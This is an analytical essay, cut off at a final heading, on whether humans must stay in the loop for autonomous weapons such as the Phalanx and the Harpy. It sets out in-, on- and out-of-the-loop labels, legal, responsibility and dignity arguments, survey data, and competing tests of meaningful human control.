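# Whether humans must stay in the loop, and what meaningful control of autonomous weapons requires

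## Decision cycles, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon system, by a definition close to the US Defense Department's, is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI policy group ARI, lists a ship's anti-missile gun and an anti-radar drone among them. According to the lawyer Elliot Winter's JURIST article *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the US Marine Corps selected a newer one in July 2026, the Bullfrog, which tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. The dispute over these weapons is largely about whether someone must be in a position to decide each time the weapon uses force, and how much that person must know and be able to do before "control" is the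 right word.

### One pass through the cycle

Every autonomous weapon runs on a program that repeats a decision cycle. It senses its surroundings, classifies what it has sensed, selects a target, and acts. The cycle doesn't itself require a pause, so the program waits for a person only if a designer or commander has made it do so.

The Phalanx is a gun that US warships carry as a last defense against missiles. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) divides the gun's work into search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The radar searches the air around the ship and detects an object. If the object meets criteria that people wrote in advance, the program classes it as a threat and the gun tracks it. Several threats may arrive together, so the system must also select one to shoot at. It can reportedly track up to six, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*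 to the UK Parliament. Against missiles and aircraft, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which continuous fire would empty in about twenty seconds. The system then checks whether the rounds destroyed the target and continues searching.

The military source of this way of thinking is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the American fighter pilot John Boyd. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s but sketched the loop only in the 1990s. Engineers had their own loop earlier. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA sorted control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without, as the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop*. Many writers now treat the two loops as one.

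### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, briefly defines three labels for robotic weapons, based on where the human stands in relation to the loop. Writers on the subject were already sorting weapons this way. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both "without any human input or interaction". A Phalanx with a human in the loop would find and follow the missile but hold its fire until a sailor approved. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while the sailor watches.

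US policy divides the same weapons into different categories. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compared the two sets of terms and found that the American term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop, so a weapon that a human supervises can still count as autonomous.

Labels such as "in the loop" also need to refer to a specific task. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) pointed out that a toaster and a land mine both have humans out of the loop once they are switched on. They applied the labels only to selecting and engaging specific targets. By that definition, an ordinary homing missile has a human in the loop even though nobody can recall it, because a person chose its target. The Phalanx has a human on the loop when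 it is left to fire by itself. They counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems that people supervise in this way, since an incoming missile or rocket leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, operates with the human out of the loop. A loitering munition is an armed drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. The Harpy searches for enemy air-defense radars. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it in *HARPY* (2025) as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and says buyers can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. The drone flies a search pattern and compares the radar signals it receives with a stored description. It repeats this cycle until a signal matches, then dives into the radar.

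Whether a person chooses the specific target depends more on how long the weapon can stay in the air than on how sophisticated it is. Scharre and Horowitz compared the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM covers its 90 kilometers at more than 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes and has no time to search for a target. Whoever fires it must already have a particular radar in mind. The Harpy, with a range of 500 kilometers and a top speed of 185 kilometers an hour, can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, and Scharre and Horowitz stressed that the person launching it knows only the kind of target and the general area. The weapon stores the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls a "target profile". The British group Article 36, in its *Comments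 on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), quoted the ICRC as saying that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)".

Neither label applies permanently to a weapon. RTX, which makes the Phalanx, says in *Last line of defense* that one version has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it. A crew that requires this step before firing has moved into the loop. IAI sells a smaller Harpy as both fully autonomous and "MITL", man in the loop. Anyone judging such a weapon has to ask which mode its users will run it in.

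### What the labels leave out

Scharre defended the labels on the website Just Security, arguing that with each move from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop, the machine gains freedom of action and people lose direct control. This seems right, but the labels only show the most a person can do. They are useful for identifying weapons that nobody can stop, because the human is out of the loop. If the human is in the loop, somebody has to act before the weapon fires, but we can't tell from the label what that person knows, how long they have, or whether they could realistically refuse.

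DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to drop the labels, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only the control of speed and distance. People disagree about weapons in the same way. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, who wrote a book on AI and national security law, holds that a human is always in the loop because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine, which means that even the Harpy has a human in the loop.

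The more serious complaint is that the labels don't specify how much control the human must have. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop. The US Army uses a land version of the Phalanx against rockets and mortar shells. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the human just presses a button to authorize the weapon, and that this "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Human Rights Watch recognized the problem in its definitions, which counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lawyer who favored such weapons but thought oversight worthless if the operator was "merely a rubber stamp".

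The term "on the loop" also fails to distinguish the power to prevent a mistaken engagement from the power to stop further ones. A sailor watching a Phalanx may be too late to prevent the first mistake but can still shut the gun down before the next engagement. Scharre and Horowitz thought this second power valuable, especially because the supervisors of these guns are on the same ship or base and can disable them by hand if the software fails.

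A collision at sea that involved no weapon shows that people can be in the loop without having effective control. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* ran into an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. People were at the controls throughout. The ship's touch-screen system let one steering station take over from another, but steering passed to a second station by accident, and in the minutes before the crash the crew did not understand who had it. The Navy blamed the crew, while the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli argues that talk of the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the operator's equipment.

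### Programs that propose targets

A decision-support system is a program that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve but does not fire weapons itself. The best-known example is the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which, according to press reports, Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets to human analysts. The Israeli military described the aim as a "full match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification that people made. JURIST reported that the US Defense Department is adopting a broader program, the Maven Smart System, which links sensor feeds, algorithms and operators.

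Together, such programs can cover most of a decision cycle. In a 2020 demonstration, the US military tried out three. TITAN gathered data from various sources, Prometheus recognized threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. The programs handled sensing, classifying and a good part of selecting, but, as DiNapoli reports, the Army lawyer Michael Meier observed that none of them is a weapon system.

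The person who launches a Harpy, an autonomous weapon, does not know in advance which radar it will hit, while the Gospel's analysts see each proposed target and formally approve or reject it. Judged by the labels alone, the Gospel is the better controlled of the two, but whether it is depends on what the approval consists of. Drafters at the United Nations had a similar worry about weapons, and the 2024 working text that Article 36 commented on extended its definition of an autonomous weapon to those needing "only nominal human input after activation". The text excluded systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover a program like the Gospel, however hasty the approvals were.

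### The rules of war and "meaningful human control"

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these systems, and three of its rules come up often in arguments about control. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, not on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

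Weighing the risk to civilians is usually quick when a Phalanx shoots at a missile over open sea. It is harder with a Harpy, because its seeker responds to radar emissions, which carry no information about who lives next to the antenna. Before launch, somebody has to consider who might be near every place in the search area where a radar could turn up.

Proportionality has no formula, either. *Killer Robots* (April 2013) makes this central to its case, arguing that nobody can state in general when civilian harm outweighs military advantage, so the rule requires a moral judgment each time. Article 36, an organization named after the treaty article on legal review of new weapons, wrote the paper to criticize British policy. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had called it "only a small technical step"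 to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had judged this entirely legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until someone defined control. It argued that a human would set some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, and that this could not be enough.

It instead asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which requires at least three things. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a given object, and the likely effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The group allowed that one attack may include several target objects, but said control stops being meaningful once a weapon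 is carrying out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining it and reported that many states had welcomed it at a UN meeting that May. UNIDIR thought it an improvement on "in or on the loop" because it addresses the quality of control as well as the presence of a human. But people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", and it was no longer clear whether the human was to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others thought that good design and reliable, predictable behavior could provide control without a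 human in the loop for each attack. Competing tests of meaningful control have multiplied since.

The American alternative to "meaningful human control" is slightly older than that phrase. A 2012 Defense Department directive used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Scharre (2023) noted that the department kept this wording when it revised the directive. Britain settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", which campaigners picked out in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, and by April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group was writing of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Article 36's original wording tied a person to each attack, whereas the American wording does not specify when in a weapon's life the judgment must happen.

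## Deciding whether a person must decide

The worry that machines will act too fast for the people in charge of them is older than most of the weapons in this dispute. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the common assumption that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He granted that people may be able to understand whatever a machine does, given long enough, but the machine may finish its task long before they understand it. He compared this to a driver who sees danger but hits a wall before he can react.

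An operator needs to know when to stop the machine as well as have the power to stop it. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they can't sense their body's position. If a machine processes data faster than people can follow, they may not realize they should have switched it off until it is too late.

Wiener thought learning machines might well come to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

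Wiener wrote that if people are going to start a machine that is too fast to interfere with, they need to make certain that the purpose they give it is what they really want, and not just something that resembles it. This puts the human decision before such a machine starts, and Wiener did not conclude that a person must approve each step.

### The argument and its three readings

Many writers on autonomous weapons want a person to decide later than that, closer to the use of force. The premises of their argument are roughly as follows.

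1. The decision cycle of an autonomous weapon repeats faster than people can deliberate.
2. Each pass through the cycle may end in a use of force.
3. Law and morality place the decision to use force on people.
4. So whoever uses such a weapon must place a person to make that decision.

Premise 2 follows from what an autonomous weapon is. Premise 1 is true of a Phalanx shooting at missiles, though how little time a person has varies greatly between weapons. Having little time explains why nobody will make the decision unless someone arranges for it, but it also makes the arrangement harder, because a person who has to decide on each pass will either slow the weapon down or approve without thinking.

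Most of the weight falls on premise 3, and what follows from it depends on what "placed to decide" means. There are at least three readings:

- **Every cycle.** A person approves each use of force before it happens.
- **A bounded run.** A person starts a run of cycles, knowing what the weapon will treat as a target, where it will operate and for how long. When the run ends, the weapon stops unless someone decides again.
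- **Fielding.** A person decides that the armed forces will have the weapon and switch it on, and nobody has to decide anything after that.

On a ship with a Phalanx gun, the every-cycle reading requires a sailor to approve each engagement. The bounded-run reading allows the captain to check the surrounding air traffic and then set the gun to fire automatically for the hour when an attack is likely. The fielding reading requires only that the navy bought the gun and told crews to leave it on. James Baker's view that a human is always in the loop comes close to the fielding reading.

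Two people can therefore agree on premise 3 and still disagree about nearly every actual weapon. The important question is how much each reason for premise 3 can establish.

### What the law asks of people

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues for the every-cycle reading. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he proposed a treaty based on the principle that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives "in each and every use of force". In his view, the person in the loop must also have training, information and time to deliberate, and must answer for the decision. He warned that a person may be "no better than an automaton" if they have to confirm a stream of targets on a screen by pressing a button.

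Asaro argues that international humanitarian law presupposes human readers, because its rules need interpretation each time someone applies them. His example is civilians who lose their protection by joining in the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as joining in if it is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Defending oneself against unlawful violence does not count, so whoever applies the test has to judge why a person is shooting. Human Rights Watch similarly argued that soldiers have to understand what a person intends to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. According to Asaro, the law gives combatants a duty to consider the lives at stake, which they cannot hand to a machine as they could a calculation. An officer can pass the duty down the chain of command, but only to another responsible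 human.

Even if Asaro is right about all of this, it doesn't quite establish the every-cycle reading. The duties fall on the people who plan or carry out an attack, and one attack can include many shots. A captain who has made sure there are no civilians in the surrounding sea and sky has made the relevant judgment for the next missile and probably for the one after it. That judgment holds as long as the facts behind it stay the same. In a town, the facts may change between shots, and then somebody has to judge again each time, as the every-cycle reading requires.

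The fielding reading fails this test because proportionality is a judgment about a particular attack, and there is no attack to assess when a ministry buys a weapon.

Asaro himself thought negotiators could debate whether to exempt borderline cases such as missile defenses, "supervisory systems", and reactive armor, which goes off when hit.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a different reason for premise 3 in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its main title with a later Article 36 paper. He began with the condition that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Armies that ignore this condition treat their enemies "like vermin", he wrote, and the relatives of the dead never learn who was responsible or why they died.

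He then imagined an aircraft, run by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considered three possible defendants: the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from its own experience, the less they could have predicted what it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery strike accepts that shells may go astray and answers for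 it when they do. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for choices that he or she didn't control. A court could punish the machine only if it could suffer in a way that people would recognize as suffering, which Sparrow did not expect for the foreseeable future. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but who can't be held responsible as adults can. He concluded that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

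This is a strong argument, but it covers fewer weapons than it might seem to. Sparrow said that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions that other modern long-range weapons don't. A Harpy is much more like artillery than like his imaginary aircraft. The officer who launches one knows what it looks for and roughly where it will look, and can answer for the result. For weapons like this, a human decision to launch the weapon on a limited run is enough to close the responsibility gap.

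Sparrow accepted that, for weapons that form their own reasons, human approval of each lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he noted that a fighter pilot may fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and if the computer was wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. So even human approval of every decision doesn't guarantee that someone is responsible, if the person approving relies on what a program reports.

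The German research institute GIGA (2026) has since restated the gap for machine learning. Programmers can't predict how a learning system will develop in use, and commanders don't understand how it reaches its decisions. GIGA distinguishes between systems that finish learning before deployment, which lawyers can in principle review beforehand, and systems that continue to learn in the field, for which such a review soon loses most of its value. This suggests that fielding only systems that have finished learning would be a partial remedy.

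Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to share responsibility for what these weapons do. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a more radical answer in 2016. They accepted that a robot might sometimes kill someone wrongly without anyone being to blame, but denied that this makes the robot impermissible. Engineers build things to a certain tolerance. If a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, and the moral question is whether the people who set the standard distributed the risk fairly. On this view, some killer robots could be permissible, and governments would have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

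Sparrow had allowed for accidents. He objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he could reply that citing a failure rate doesn't give a grieving family much of an answer. This part of the dispute probably depends on whether the people killed are owed someone who is responsible for their deaths, or only that the risk they faced was fair.

It matters less than it seems for the three readings, though. A failure rate applies to the conditions in which testers measured it, so somebody still has to judge whether today's conditions are similar enough. The philosopher Susanne Burri similarly argues that commanders should deploy the weapon only where they can tell that the conditions for permissible killing are met, and should take the blame if they deploy it elsewhere. This duty amounts to a decision on a bounded run. Neither Sparrow nor his critics give much support to the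 view that fielding the weapon is enough.

### Dignity

Unlike the two arguments so far, which are partly about mistakes and crimes, the argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that committed neither. Its best-known advocate was Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who reported on lethal autonomous robots to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He told the council that the taking of any human life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation" and called war without reflection "mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, noted that some governments had since adopted this argument.

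Asaro similarly wrote that even if a machine were measurably better than people at choosing targets, its choices would still need human review before it used lethal force. Heyns (2017) held that the rights to life and dignity would rule out full autonomy even if autonomous weapons clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, give campaigners a tactical reason to lead with dignity. If campaigners object to a weapon only because it can't tell civilians from combatants, the weapon becomes acceptable once it can tell them apart.

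If each potential victim is owed some deliberation, a person must decide on every cycle, which is a stronger requirement than the other arguments support. A commander who starts a bounded run may not know who will enter the area, and so can't have deliberated about them. The requirement applies only to weapons that are aimed at people or likely to kill them, because an incoming missile isn't owed deliberation.

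The main difficulty is that war has never involved much deliberation of this kind. Gunners who shell a map square don't consider the people in it one by one. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concluded that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too. She advised against relying on dignity alone. One could reply that somebody chose the map square and thought about who might be there, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a limited area can say the same.

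So defenders of the every-cycle reading have to explain what is distinctively wrong with being selected by a machine. Perhaps the wrong is that a shell fragment hits whoever is in the way, whereas a target profile sorts people, and a person dies because sensor readings matched a description that nobody checked against that person. This argument has some force, especially against a weapon that picks out people by how they look or move. It is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares mainly about how many people die, and in Heyns's own hard case, protecting dignity means losing a large number of lives.

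### Public conscience and the nine-country survey

The Martens clause, long included in treaties on the law of war, leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to it, which makes public opinion somewhat relevant, although poll results are not the same as public conscience.

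*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence. It surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal. Each group ranged from AI that gives people information to AI that acts alone. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements of principle about lethal machines on another seven-point scale.

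The table shows average answers to one statement of principle and two of the lethal uses.

| Country | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defense system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.49 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
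| Germany | 6.17 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.83 | 4.31 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. (The paper puts the midpoint at 3.5, which would be right for a scale starting at 0.) On average, people leaned slightly toward accepting a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, even though they agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The autonomous system scored lower than a program that only suggests attacks, by between 0.22 points in Taiwan and 0.65 in Germany.

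The wording may explain part of this. The question described a defense system and "enemy units", which could be vehicles, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. The averages may also slightly overstate support for military AI, because people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to rate none of the six uses. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they couldn't assess any of them.

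Principled opposition predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. Whether people thought AI was good for society was a much stronger predictor in both cases.

The survey shows public unease about removing people from lethal decisions. But we can't infer from it which of the three readings the public favors, because it didn't include a question about what "human control" requires. Someone who gave the statement of principle a 7 might have been thinking of a soldier approving each shot, or of an officer who sets limits and then switches the weapon on. The results are decent evidence for premise 3 but almost no evidence for the every-cycle reading.

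### If machines obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. As Asaro describes the proposal, programmers would translate humanitarian law and the rules of engagement into constraints, and an "ethical governor" would block any action that the constraints forbid. A robot could also hold its fire and risk destruction where nobody would expect a soldier to do so. If this worked, requiring a human to make each decision might lead to more civilian deaths.

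Asaro gave several replies. One was that computers couldn't weigh competing interpretations of a rule as human lawyers do. That was reasonable in 2012, but it is a risky basis for a permanent rule now that language models argue both sides of legal questions. His better reply was that a program that outperforms people at telling civilians from combatants could advise a human and leave the decision to use force to that person. He also pointed out that soldiers who operate weapons remotely already avoid much of the fear that leads to mistakes.

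An army could go beyond the advisory arrangement by fitting an ethical governor to a weapon that a human fires, since the governor only blocks attacks. The weapon would then shoot only if both the person and the program allowed it. Arkin's case supports letting machines veto attacks at least as well as it supports letting them decide to fire.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. When there is no time to take advice, or when people overrule good advice too often, a machine acting alone might still do less harm. Arkin's argument would then defeat the legal case for a human decision on every cycle, leaving only the argument from dignity. But his weapon would still have to be used where it performs well. GIGA judges that the autonomous weapons now deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban surroundings. A commander who knew that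 a weapon worked well in open desert and badly in cities would still have to decide where to send it, so the objection doesn't defeat the bounded-run reading.

### Speed and competition

Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, explained why armies will want them. Missiles and aircraft keep getting faster, and in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, the time for a decision may shrink below what a human needs. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and might disable a whole force of robots that way. Once one country has weapons that can attack without human approval, its rivals will have a powerful incentive to build them too.

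Asaro replied that none of this is inevitable. Successful inventions tend to look inevitable because people forget the failures, and whether a weapon is adopted depends partly on what other countries will tolerate. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions haven't ended the use of either, but they have made both harder to produce profitably and to use without consequences. Asaro also warned that fast machines on opposing sides could start or escalate a conflict that no government wanted. He compared this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a 1,000-point fall in the Dow Jones index.

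Both sides have a point, but the argument from speed applies to fewer cases than its advocates sometimes suggest. It is strongest for a ship under missile attack, where waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. It is much weaker for an attack on a bridge or a warehouse, where a ten-minute delay would not let the target escape. The argument from jamming is harder to dismiss, because jamming can cut off an operator even when the target is slow. In either case, a person who cannot approve each attack could still authorize a series of them beforehand by setting what the weapon may attack, where, and until when.

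The argument also doesn't establish whether the fast weapon is permissible. A country that would lose by obeying a rule has a motive to break it, and perhaps a reason to seek an agreement that binds its rivals to the same rule, but the requirement of proportionality still applies when the enemy is faster.

### If existing law is enough

A more modest objection is that no new rule is needed. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro answered at length, argued that autonomy in weapons was inevitable but would come gradually. They thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be unworkable and ethically questionable, since some of these weapons might spare civilians. They preferred that the United States help shape norms as the technology develops.

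Asaro considered this a slippery slope, though its defenders thought the steps could be controlled. Each small step can look acceptable, and at the end nobody is deciding anything. He wanted a line that people could recognize before they crossed it. In 2011, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, asked more cautiously whether the existing rules are clear enough when applied to such an unusual technology.

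Existing law requires people to judge an attack, but it seems unclear on the important point of how long that judgment remains valid once a machine is carrying the attack out. Governments at the United Nations have been arguing about whether to fill this gap. Even if existing law is enough, the main argument still holds, because existing law can only be enough because it already requires commanders to verify targets and weigh civilian harm in each attack, which is premise 3. Someone who relies on existing law has therefore accepted at least the bounded-run reading.

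### How long one decision can last

Much of the disagreement between the every-cycle and bounded-run readings is therefore about how long a run may last. The every-cycle reading limits a run to one cycle, while a run that never ends is hard to distinguish from fielding. For runs between these extremes, under the legal argument, a decision lasts only as long as the person who made it has good reason to believe that the facts behind it still hold.

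A Phalanx over open sea might run for some hours without a person approving each shot, and if the incoming object is a missile, the target's dignity is not in question. The paper *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* takes a compatible view. It would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems aimed at objects, but restrict it for lethal weapons and for those that could seriously endanger peace. Wherever airliners fly, a gun that can also shoot at aircraft needs a shorter run or a person approving each shot.

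The Harpy is harder to classify. It targets objects, but people may be near them, and it can search for hours. A launch against a small area that somebody has recently checked could meet the bounded-run reading. A launch without prior intelligence probably couldn't, unless the user had some other good reason to think there were no civilians near any radar in the area.

The case for requiring a person to decide on every cycle is clearest for a weapon that hunts for individual people in an inhabited town. The facts can change whenever a door opens, so the legal argument is enough to support this requirement without the argument from dignity. If there is no time for a person to decide, the weapon shouldn't be used in that town.

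## Choosing a test of meaningful control

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful control, but they agree much less about what else control requires. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook called the standard of meaningful control "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) found that it still had no universally accepted definition.

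Five accounts of meaningful control can be compared by applying them to two imaginary launches of the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars. In both launches, nobody can call the weapon back. In the checked launch, an officer sends it to search a small headland for twenty minutes. Intelligence staff suspect that a mobile radar is hidden there, and a surveillance aircraft that searched the headland within the past hour saw no civilians. In the blind launch, the officer sends it along a hundred kilometers of inhabited coast for two hours, with no prior intelligence.

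### Article 36's four elements

Article 36's 2013 paper asked for adequate information, a positive action to start the attack, and accountability. For a UN meeting in April 2016, Article 36 (2016) expanded these requirements into four elements:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds in expected ways, is not prone to failure, fails safely when it does fail, and works in a way its users can understand.
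- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- **Timely human judgment and action, and a potential for timely intervention.**
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** This extends beyond the commander to the people who make and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

The information may come from many people and machines, but it has to come together at some point so that somebody can make an informed judgment. It also goes out of date. Article 36 thought that some way of stopping a weapon "may be necessary" if it operates for a long time, so the power to intervene is not a fixed requirement for every weapon.

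In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the same meeting, Roff and Moyes set an even looser standard. They allowed the intervention to come from another system or a process instead of a human, and thought "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days. A second program that shuts down the first may be a very good safety feature, but it doesn't give a person any more control over what happens.

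Article 36 still wanted a new human judgment for each attack, but the law doesn't specify how large one attack can be. The group worried that armies would count larger and larger operations as single attacks, which would reduce the human judgment over each one to a formality. If a weapon hits several vehicles in an area the commander knows well, that may reasonably be one attack. As the area grows, the commander knows less about what surrounds the vehicles, and at some point the legal assessment becomes unreasonable. We can't determine that point from either the law or the four elements.

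The checked launch probably passes because the officer knows what the weapon looks for and who is on the headland, and the situation there is unlikely to change much in twenty minutes. The blind launch fails because the officer lacks the required information about the context. This problem is worse because the search lasts two hours and nobody can stop it.

Many real launches will fall between these two, and the elements help less with those. Article 36 said that each area needs its own test of sufficiency, but left governments to work out the tests. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, written for a UN session in March 2025, said a main shortcoming of the UN draft was that it did not clearly require users to understand a system and its potential effects where they use it.

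### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

A month after the paper in which they compared the Harpy with the HARM, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to derive a standard from the weapons that armies already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. They considered the pilot to be in control nonetheless, because the pilot uses this information to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. They arrived at three essential components:

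1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre were arguing against stricter requirements that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro helped found, had proposed in 2014. The committee had asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, take an active part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. They didn't think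 commanders needed to be able to abort an attack. In their view, people control a fire-and-forget weapon if they understand how it will behave in a given environment and what its limits are.

The reply works better for rocks than for the Harpy. A rock lands within seconds, so the thrower has little reason to want it back. The Harpy may search for two hours, and in that time a family may move into the farmhouse next to the radar. Horowitz and Scharre could say that their second component already covers this, since an officer can't have sufficient information about what a place will be like in two hours. I think that's right, but then whether the second component is met depends heavily on how long the weapon searches, which the three components don't mention.

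Their method has a related weakness. A standard that has to approve the weapons armies use without controversy can't easily show that one of those uses lacks control. They chose this method because governments were unlikely to adopt a definition that outlawed much of what they already had.

On this account, the checked launch passes, but the blind launch fails the second component unless the officer has another good reason to think that no civilians are near any radar on the coast.

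### Tracking and tracing

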